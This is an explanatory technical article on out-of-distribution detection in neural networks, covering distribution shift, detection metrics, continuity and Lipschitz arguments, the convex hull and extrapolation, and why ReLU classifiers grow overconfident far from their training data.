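# Out-of-distribution detection in neural networks: why it is hard, and whether models can know when they are outside their training data

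## What does it mean for an input to be outside the training distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017, though several older fields (anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition) work on nearly the same problem. They all face the difficulty that a neural network returns an output for any input of the right size, whether or not it resembles the training examples. This is because the network is a long chain of arithmetic, whose constants a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs match the labels on those examples.

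A network trained only to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs has one output for each class, and a last step turns the two outputs into probabilities that sum to one. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, it still splits the probability between cat and dog, because it has no third output for "neither". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the network may label the aeroplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs.

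Most machine learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It does not hold in hospitals, on roads or at airports. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compares how three networks outline tumours in liver scans from outside collections. When they failed completely, two of the networks had average top probabilities of 0.41 to 0.46, low enough to serve as a warning. The third reached about 0.98 while outlining the wrong structure.

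A self-driving car can detect a hazard and still respond badly to it. In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), regulators found that on faster roads the cars could slow down after detecting standing water and still fail to stop. It is unclear whether the flood should count as OOD, since the failure was in the response. Handing the decision to a person can also fail. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco during which robotaxis at dark traffic signals all requested confirmation from human staff at once. The staff could not keep up, and cars stalled in traffic.

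### Distributions and shifts

A distribution assigns probability to possible inputs. For the cat-dog network, it describes the process that produced the photographs, including which animals, cameras and websites they came from and who selected them. A distribution's support is the region of input space where it places probability. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution that produced the training data, or from some stated reference distribution, and an OOD input comes from a different one.

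An OOD distribution can overlap the ID distribution. Li and colleagues give a toy case in which ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The value 1 is equally likely under either curve, so no detector can tell which one produced it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors. They count a distribution as OOD only if almost all of its probability lies where the reference distribution places essentially none. The two bell curves overlap too much to meet that condition, but photographs of cars meet it when the reference is a set of labelled animal pictures.

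Researchers usually sort the changes into two types, covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the labelling rule p(y | x) stays the same, where x is the input and y is its correct label. For example, a noisy photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. Under semantic shift, inputs come from classes that had zero probability in training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition (2024)* illustrates both with a driving system. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the training classes did not include bicycles, and driving at night is a covariate shift if the training images were taken in the daytime.

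OOD inputs also vary in how much they differ from the training data, from near-OOD inputs, which resemble it closely, to far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other objects (bottles, apples) as near, and digits and textures as far. ImageNet-1K is harder to divide this way because it has a thousand varied classes, so they grouped its test collections by how well existing detectors did on them. As a result, iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, is far-OOD in their benchmark but near-OOD in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models (2025)*, a survey that describes the near/far grouping as based on semantic similarity.

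### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A classifier processes an image in layers. The last hidden layer outputs a vector of numbers called features. The network uses these to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If a cat-and-dog classifier is given a picture of an aeroplane and computes logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. Logits of −1 and −4 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits.

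An OOD score is a number computed for each input, for example from the network's logits or features. The detector flags inputs whose score is above a threshold. One simple score is one minus the largest softmax probability, which gives less confident predictions higher scores. Some papers reverse the sign and flag low scores instead, which is equivalent.

Two metrics dominate the literature, and ten invented scores are enough to compute both. Higher means more anomalous.

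| Inputs | OOD scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID inputs | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Five OOD inputs | 0.15, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The OOD score of 0.15 exceeds two of the ID scores, 0.50 exceeds four, and 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 each exceed all five. That makes 21 pairs in the right order, so AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5.

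FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just above 0.60. Two of the five OOD inputs (0.15 and 0.50) fall below it, so FPR@95 is 40%.

AUROC and FPR@95 can change by quite different amounts. If the ID input at 0.60 had scored 0.85 instead, AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.76, while FPR@95 would double to 80%, because the threshold would have to rise to accept that one input as ID. FPR@95 also depends on which class is treated as positive. Zhang and colleagues use OOD, so their metric is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the original ten scores, that would be 60%, not 40%.

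Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are, which matters a great deal in practice. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Even with an FPR@95 of zero, the detector raises about fifty false alarms for every OOD input it catches.

### Unfamiliar, unsure, wrong and ignorant

Discussions of OOD detection tend to treat four questions as one: whether the input comes from another distribution, whether the model is unsure of the label, whether its answer is wrong, and whether it lacks the knowledge to answer. These questions are easy to confuse because they often have the same answer.

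Whether an input comes from another distribution depends on the data, not on any particular model, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning (2023)* notes. An image of an aeroplane is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on cats and dogs, and it would still be so for a much better classifier trained on the same data.

Uncertainty about the label is a property of the model's output, and ordinary ID inputs can cause it. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it, so it is reasonable for a network to spread its probability over them. Li and colleagues took ImageNet images that human annotators had given more than one label and tried to use the network's uncertainty to separate them from images of unseen classes. The AUROC was only around 0.6. They also found that networks were about as certain on pictures of striped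 textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and detection was close to chance. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation (2026)* describes the same pattern in human annotators, who can disagree about an in-distribution image and agree at once about one that is clearly OOD.

Safety usually depends on whether the model's answer is correct. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call the set of inputs that a model gets right its scope, and argue that a safety monitor should look for inputs outside the scope rather than outside the distribution. They tested a standard image network on CIFAR-10 test images that they brightened in steps. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% when the brightness factor was doubled, tripled and quadrupled. A monitor that rejected every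 image in the 80.4% group as OOD would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught. A monitor that rejected only OOD images would also miss the errors on the originals, where 6.3% of the answers were wrong.

Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can miss a network's errors and reject its correct answers. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector by using the known OOD and in-distribution (ID) labels, and tested it on 27 OOD test sets and two network designs. When the OOD images came from new classes, every rejection was justified because the network had no correct label to give. But in at least half of these tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ID images. Results were worse for altered images, where the detector also rejected many correct answers. The percentages depend on the mix of ID and OOD images in the test.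 In a deployment where OOD inputs are rarer, mistakes on ID inputs make up a larger share of all errors, so a perfect OOD detector would catch a smaller share.

The same gap exists in medicine. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* examines a deployed model using data from 73 clinical sites. It notes that most earlier work on medical images defined OOD by attributes chosen in advance, such as disease type, and rarely checked whether the detectors found actual failures.

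A model can lack knowledge about an input that is inside its training distribution. Suppose the cat-dog network gives 50:50 for two photographs. One is so blurred that nobody could tell which animal it shows, and more training data would not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. The other shows a hairless cat, a breed that appears twice in the training set, and a few hundred more examples would resolve the uncertainty. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not having seen enough data. The hairless cat is rare but still in-distribution. With only two classes, a network that has learned nothing about hairless cats will still label about half of them correctly by luck. OOD inputs typically bring high epistemic uncertainty, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that this is not guaranteed even for new classes and depends on the assumptions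 built into the model.

### Outside of what?

Nobody has access to the training distribution itself. The builder of a detector has only a finite sample from it, such as the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 or the roughly 1.2 million in ImageNet-1K, and that sample does not specify where the distribution ends.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every training point, is a poor boundary for ID inputs, because in high dimensions new samples from the same distribution rarely fall inside it. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, new points tend to fall inside the hull only after roughly 2^(d/2)/d samples, by a theorem for large d. That is already about 11 trillion samples at 100 dimensions, and the ImageNet images in the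 paper's experiments have 150,528 dimensions. Using a trained network's features instead of pixels does not solve the problem. With just 30 of those features, about 1% of ImageNet test images and none of the CIFAR ones fell inside the hull.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training data are unambiguously in-distribution (ID). That seems too strong as a claim about distributions, because held-out test images come from the same collection process and networks classify them well. But it is right about geometry, since a point's position relative to the training sample does not determine whether it belongs to the distribution. In practice, researchers declare the test split ID and then choose something else to be out-of-distribution (OOD). *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning (2025)* notes that the task therefore depends on how researchers construct the OOD examples.

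The choice is awkward even for new classes. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) imagine a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. If it has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, it is not obvious that a cat is OOD. Real test sets are ambiguous too. An earlier collection of supposedly unseen classes included "pastry dough", although "dough" is an ImageNet-1K class. To build a cleaner set, the three researchers spent 20 hours picking 637 classes by hand, and avoided pairs such as violin and viola that human labellers cannot reliably tell apart.

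The distribution has to be defined by what the system is for, as the survey by Yang and colleagues recommends. For most classifiers that means the set of labels, so a blurry dog should still be classified as a dog. A medical classifier may need to reject anything that departs at all from its training images. In aviation, engineers write down the conditions the system should operate in, such as position and weather. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They check each image against the specified conditions separately from its resemblance to the training data, because a landing can be within those conditions and still look like nothing in the training set. Large language models have no such specification, and *Specification-Aware Predictive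 Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses image classifiers for its OOD tests because it is unclear what would count as OOD for a model whose training data are vast and often undisclosed.

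## Does continuity prevent a network from having a hard boundary?

Continuity forces a neural network's output to change gradually between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but the transition can be too narrow to matter, and a threshold turns it into a sharp rule anyway. A common argument is therefore only partly right when it holds that a detector has no boundary to find because the network treats inputs as points in a vector space and interpolates smoothly between its training examples. The larger difficulty is that training does not determine where the transition should be, even after a developer has settled what should count as in-distribution.

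### Lookup tables and functions

A lookup table stores keys with their values, such as employee numbers with names. If someone enters a number that is not in the table, the program returns an error. The stored keys therefore form a hard boundary, and every query is either inside or outside it.

A neural network has no such list and only does arithmetic on its inputs. Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes a cat logit of 2*a* − *b* and a dog logit of *b* − *a*. If the training inputs all lay between 0 and 1, the input (1000, −7) is far outside that range, but the network still computes logits of 2007 and −1007, because multiplication and subtraction work on any numbers.

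Softmax does not add such a step. Every power of *e* is positive, so every class gets a positive share. Even a 50:50 output does not mean the input is strange, because it is also the right output for the blurred photograph in the previous section. A developer can add a third class for "none of these", but the network then needs training examples of that class, and nobody can collect examples of everything that is neither a cat nor a dog.

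A hard boundary is easy to get if its position does not matter. A lookup table of the CIFAR-10 training images would have one, because it would return an error for any image it did not contain. But a new photograph of a cat would almost never match a stored image in all 3,072 colour values, so the table would return an error for nearly every new in-distribution input. A network is useful because it gives an answer for new inputs, which is also why it gives no error message when an input is out-of-distribution.

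### The argument from continuity

Suppose a continuous OOD score is 0 for an ID photograph x₁ and 1 for an OOD photograph x₂. As α goes from 0 to 1, (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂ moves in a straight line from x₁ to x₂, which on a screen would look like the first photograph fading into the second. By the intermediate value theorem, the score takes every value between 0 and 1, including 0.5, somewhere along that line. The same holds for any other unbroken path between them, and for any connected input space that contains both.

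*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) plots a network's output along lines between pairs of images. The network classified CIFAR-10 images as ships or planes, using 200 numbers that summarised each image. Most of the lines crossed the decision boundary once. The paper also reports a search for the nearest point to each image where the network scored the two classes equally. That point was 0.178 away for one image and 2.14 away for another.

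The intermediate value theorem does not give the transition a minimum width, but a Lipschitz constant does. A function s has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. L is thus a limit on steepness. If L = 5, moving from a score of 0.1 to 0.9 is a change of 0.8, which needs a distance of at least 0.8 / 5 = 0.16.

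A distance of 0.16 is very short for an image. With the colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture scaled to run from 0 to 1, changing each of the 3,072 values by about 0.003 moves the picture that far in Euclidean distance. A change of 0.003 is less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A score with L = 5 could therefore go from near-certain acceptance to near-certain rejection without any change that a person could see.

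### How steep trained networks are

A perfectly hard rule, such as a plane with 0 on one side and 1 on the other, has no finite Lipschitz constant, as *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out. A continuous network can approximate such a rule, and the training data may lead it to do so. If two training points with different labels are 0.01 apart and the outputs must be 0 and 1, the network's Lipschitz constant has to be at least 100.

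Computing the constant exactly is intractable for large networks, so researchers bound it. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, which can grow quickly with depth (*LipsFormer*, 2023). The steepest slope at any training example gives a lower bound. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed both for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and found them about 40 orders of magnitude apart.

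They argue that the lower bound is much closer to the steepness that matters. To check this, they trained a small network on points from three classes in a square 10 units wide and measured the slope at a million places. The steepest slope was about 144, close to the lower bound of 136 and far below the upper bound of 389. The slope was greatest at the boundaries between classes, where a slope of 144 allows the output to change by 0.8 within 0.006 units. Training also made networks steeper. In two networks of very different widths, the lower bound grew 63-fold and 40-fold.

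Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs because of self-attention, the operation that mixes information between positions in a text. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the known bounds hold only for inputs within a bounded region.

A transformer can have a small Lipschitz constant, but so far only with a large loss of accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the constant of a 145-million-parameter language model below 10 throughout training. The model predicted 21.2% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. When they relaxed the limits enough to match the baseline, the guaranteed bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. This is a worst case, calculated by combining the bounds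 of the model's parts, and they found the model operating far below it. But a bound this large doesn't guarantee any useful minimum width for the model's transitions.

### Separating two sets

The intermediate scores do no harm if they fall where no inputs occur. Urysohn's lemma guarantees that this is possible for any two disjoint closed sets (closed meaning that each set includes its own edge) in a space with distances. There is always a continuous function that is exactly 0 on one set and exactly 1 on the other. With A as the ID set and B as the OOD set, one such function is

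s(x) = d(x, A) / (d(x, A) + d(x, B)),

where d(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest point of A. Take A as the numbers from 0 to 1 and B as those from 3 to 4. The score is 0 throughout A and 1 throughout B. It is 0.25 at 1.5 and 0.5 at 2, both of which lie in the gap.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, used a similar construction for labelled classes. They subtracted the distance to one class from the distance to the other and took the sign of the result, which gives a classifier that is perfectly accurate and unaffected by small changes to the input. They also measured the gaps between classes in real image datasets and found that any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differed by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. These gaps are between classes in a finite sample, so they do not show that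 ID and OOD inputs are equally well separated.

If OOD means everything outside A, there may be no gap. Even then, continuity does not rule out a perfect detector, because d(x, A) is a continuous score that is zero on A and positive everywhere else. If the two distributions overlap, as the bell curves in the previous section do, no function can separate them, continuous or not.

A threshold turns any of these scores into a hard accept-or-reject rule. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts an input that scores 0.4999 and flags one that scores 0.5001, though the two may be almost identical. Discontinuous rules also separate nearly identical inputs, because any rule that accepts part of a connected space and rejects the rest has a boundary with accepted and rejected inputs arbitrarily close to it.

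Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, argue the opposite, that continuity itself makes it hard for classifiers to be both accurate and robust. They cite a result that, on some domains with holes, certain surfaces cannot be the decision boundary of any continuous function. They concede that this does not rule out continuous classifiers in general. The result matters even less for detection, because a detector only has to be right on the ID and OOD inputs and does not have to reproduce a surface fixed in advance. The distance formula above works whether or not the space has holes.

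The number of units in a network's layers can limit the boundaries it can form. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, prove that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of a decision region is unbounded. Such a network cannot enclose its training data, because any region it labels "cat" extends to infinity. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) shows that if every hidden layer is narrower than the input, each class almost always gets a single connected region. One layer with one more unit than the input has dimensions is enough to remove this restriction. Both results concern narrow networks, and a sufficiently wide continuous network can enclose its data, but they do not establish whether training will lead it to do so.

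### What the training loss leaves open

The usual training loss for a classifier is the average of −log p(correct label) over the training examples. It contains no term for any other input, so two functions that agree on those examples have the same loss.

In a one-dimensional version of the cat-dog problem, all the cats lie between −3 and −1 and all the dogs between 1 and 3. One network gives the probability of "dog" as 1 / (1 + e^(−5x)). A second gives the same values between −4 and 4, returns smoothly to 0.5 by −5 and 5, and stays there. Both are continuous, and they have the same training loss and the same accuracy on new cats and dogs from the training ranges. At x = 10, the first gives "dog" a probability of almost 1, while the second gives 0.5. The second network has an edge near 4, but moving that edge to 40 would not change the loss.

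Classifiers with similar accuracy can have very different upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants. Newhouse and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, and the bound was 15.2 for one and 7,618.8 for the other.

What fills the gap is the architecture and the training algorithm. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out how a small training step moves the features F(x) of an arbitrary input x:

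dF(x)/dt = − Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) gₘ

The sum runs over the training examples xₘ, gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of xₘ, and Θ(x, xₘ) measures how much a weight change that moves the features of xₘ also moves those of x. If x resembles no training example in this sense, its features barely move. When they trained a small network on handwritten digits, the features of the digits moved away from their common starting point, while those of clothing pictures stayed near it.

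So training can produce a signal that a detector can use, but only as a by-product. Because Θ depends on the architecture, two networks with the same loss may treat the same unfamiliar input differently. In many common networks, confidence even rises with distance from the data, as the next section explains. The section after that uses learning theory to examine whether ID data could ever be enough to locate the boundary.

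### Interpolation and the convex hull

The argument from smoothness also depends on the assumption that networks interpolate, a word researchers use in different ways. Some mean only that a model fits its training data with zero error. Others mean, loosely, that it blends nearby examples. Balestriero and colleagues define it geometrically. In their definition, a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training set and extrapolates when the input falls outside.

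The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. If the points are single numbers, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest.

Dimension matters because an input must be in range on every coordinate to lie inside the convex hull of the training data. Given 1,000 random numbers, a new one from the same source falls within their range with probability 999/1001, or 99.8%. If an input consists of 3,072 independent numbers, the probability that all of them fall within their ranges is only about 0.2%. The probability of lying inside the hull is lower still, because the hull fills only part of the box that those ranges define.

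The features of a trained network show the same decline. With 10 features, chosen at random from 512, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull. With 20 features it was 26%, and with 30 it was the 1% already mentioned. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but low intrinsic dimension alone does not prevent the decline. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data on a curve, which has only one intrinsic dimension. The curve bent through all the dimensions of the surrounding space, and the number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the number of those dimensions. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding further dimensions around it made no difference.

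They conclude that deployed models extrapolate nearly all the time and often do it well, so extrapolation in this sense is not a sign of failure. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that generalising from high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when the distribution does not change.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometric argument but objects to the choice of space. He took the 128 features in the last hidden layer of small networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and trained a second network to compress and reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data.

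This does not settle the matter in favour of interpolation, because bending a space changes which points are inside a hull. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that compression can mislead by using common techniques to map the corners of a high-dimensional cube into two dimensions. No corner lies in the hull of the others, yet the maps placed many of them in the middle.

Bonnasse-Gahot's second result is more useful for detection. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than hull membership did. He could compare the two because, with 16 compressed dimensions, about half of the test images fell inside the hull. Images far from any training example were misclassified more often even inside the hull, and images just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly. The pattern also held in the original 128 features, though some distance measures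 failed for the weakest CIFAR-10 networks.

The hull also includes images unlike any in the training data. The midpoint between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog is inside the hull by definition, but it is a double exposure that looks like neither. Both sides of this dispute agree that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a network will be right. Distance to the training data is a better guide, but the developer still has to choose how to measure it and where to set the cutoff.

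### From tokens to vectors

Text is discrete. A language model splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, then uses each token's number to fetch a vector, called an embedding, from a table learned in training. This is an actual lookup table, but in most current models it never returns a missing-key error, because the splitting step breaks an unknown word, such as an invented surname, into smaller pieces that are in the vocabulary. The rest of the network works on the vectors and ends with a softmax over the whole vocabulary.

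*Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) denotes the set of texts of n tokens by Vⁿ, where V is the vocabulary. These texts are isolated points, with no prompt halfway between "Paris" and "Lima". The intermediate value theorem therefore does not apply to prompts, and a score can jump from 0 to 1 when one token changes. The embedding table also holds finitely many vectors, which keeps the inputs within a bounded region, as the Lipschitz bounds for self-attention require.

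The network is still continuous between those points. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, extend transformers to continuous inputs and report that models including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral implicitly represent sentences as continuous functions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) proposes that the output for an unseen embedding can be approximated by blending the outputs for known ones. The proof assumes that a blend of two embeddings always produces the corresponding blend of outputs, a strong assumption for a network with many nonlinear layers.

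The continuity objection therefore doesn't apply to text, which is discrete, but detection is no easier. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens, and a list of those in the training data would leave out almost every sensible question. A language model does have the advantage over the cat-dog network that it can write "I don't know" using ordinary tokens, even though its softmax also has no "none of these" option.

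## What does a network do far from its training data?

Many neural networks become almost certain of one class when an input is far enough from their training data. Images cannot get arbitrarily far away because pixel values are bounded, and on unfamiliar images the outputs often move towards a constant, fairly cautious prediction instead. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of distance.

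Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the first result for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Standard image classifiers such as ResNet50 use it throughout.

### Why confidence rises with distance

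Each ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by and adds constants, so its logits for an input x have the affine form Vx + a. The matrix V has one row of slopes for each class, and the vector a holds the offsets. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of polytopes is finite.

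For an input x, the point tx moves away from the origin along a straight ray as the factor t grows. Polytopes are convex, meaning that each contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a polytope and return to it. Because there are only finitely many polytopes, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last polytope, the logit of class k is t(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. The gap between classes k and j is therefore

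t(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ).

The second term is fixed, while the first grows in proportion to t. If k is the class with the largest vₖ · x, the gap between its logit and that of every other class grows without limit. The softmax probability of k is 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gap)), summed over the other classes, so it tends to 1.

The full theorem assumes only that V has no two identical rows in any polytope. Under this condition, for almost every x and any ε > 0, there is a factor t and a class k such that the network gives class k a probability of at least 1 − ε at tx. The probability tends to 1 as t goes to infinity. "Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which the leading classes tie exactly.

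Suppose a cat-dog network has a single input x, a dog logit of 2 · max(0, x) and a cat logit that is always 1. For positive x, the dog logit minus the cat logit is 2x − 1, so the probability of "dog" is 0.731 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 3, and within six billionths of 1 at x = 10. If all the dogs in training lay between 1 and 3, the network would assign "dog" a higher probability at x = 10 than it does for any of them.

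Negative inputs show why the theorem needs its condition. The ReLU outputs zero there, so both logits have a slope of zero and the two rows of V are identical. The gap stays at −1 and the probability of "cat" at 0.731, however far x goes. A ReLU network's confidence therefore doesn't have to rise far from its data. But a ReLU network that returned to 50:50 outside its data, like the second network in the previous section's example, would need identical rows in its outer regions. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that ordinary training would produce identical rows in all such regions, and they leave open how a developer could enforce this.

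A common way to calibrate an overconfident classifier is to divide its logits by a constant T, called the temperature. With T = 10, the confidence at x = 3 falls from 0.993 to 0.622, but it returns to 0.993 at x = 25.5. A larger T only moves that point further out. Adding an ordinary "none of these" class does not solve the problem either, because it just adds a row to V, and another class may have a steeper slope in the direction of the input.

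The factor t does not have to be large. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for the one trained on CIFAR-10, and 28.1 for the one trained on photographs of house numbers.

The theorem does not apply to some architectures. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input to a standard size, keeps the logits bounded. Most transformers use it or a close variant. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, does not guarantee bounded logits because it only controls their size on the training set. Bounded logits can still give high confidence, since with two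 classes a gap of 10 between the logits gives a probability of 0.99995.

### Networks whose confidence fades

A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distances between an input and the training examples:

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ wₖᵢ e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here wₖᵢ is the weight of training example xᵢ for class k, and γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K.

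Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. For a cat-dog network with γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, r has to be at least 2.92. Beyond that distance, both probabilities are between 0.49 and 0.51. Making A ten times larger only raises the distance to 3.29, while reducing γ to 0.01 makes it ten times longer.

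The choice of γ therefore largely determines where the network stops being confident. The bound also applies to ID inputs, so a new cat photograph 3 units from every training photograph would get about 50:50. This problem is a milder version of the one with the lookup table, which returned an error for every new cat. Hein and colleagues described finding a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

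### Images live in a box

An image with d colour values between 0 and 1 lies in the box [0, 1]^d. A ray leaves this box after a finite distance, possibly long before it reaches its last polytope, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. It is more relevant to measurements without fixed limits, such as a blood test result entered in the wrong units.

Overconfidence is still easy to find on images with valid colour values. When Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of noise images and then clipped them back to the valid range, ordinary networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. These networks were often confident on unscaled noise too. On smoothed noise, the CIFAR-10 network's top probability averaged 0.825.

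They tried to fix this by changing the training. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises high confidence on them. The noise comes from shuffled pixels of training images and from random values, blurred to give it some large-scale structure. The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches around each noise image for the version that gives the highest confidence, and penalises high confidence on that version instead. The search can change each colour value by up to 0.3. The table gives the average top probability of their CIFAR-10 networks, which would be 0.1 if a network gave all ten classes equal probability. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of small photographs with a hundred different classes.

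| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA removed the network's confidence on noise but not on worst-case noise, and ACET removed nearly all of both. Neither method increased the error rate on CIFAR-10, which was 8.87% for both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. The benefit carried over to house numbers but not to CIFAR-100, so training on noise seems to do little to reduce a network's confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects.

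The theorem still holds for these networks because their architecture is unchanged. ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### An added class that wins at a distance

Rashid and colleagues changed the architecture instead. Their method, PreLoad, adds a class for OOD inputs whose logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with positive weights. The ordinary logits grow only in proportion to the features, so the added logit eventually overtakes them. They prove that, under a similar condition on rows, a ReLU network assigns almost any input to the added class if the input is far enough from the training data.

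In the one-dimensional example, suppose the added class has a logit of 0.1x² for positive x. At x = 3 the network still gives "dog" a probability of 0.987. At x = 10 that probability is above 0.9999, even though all the training dogs lay between 1 and 3. "Dog" and the added class are equally probable at x = 20, and the added class has almost all the probability by x = 30. The proof shows that a crossing point exists, but its position depends on the learned weights.

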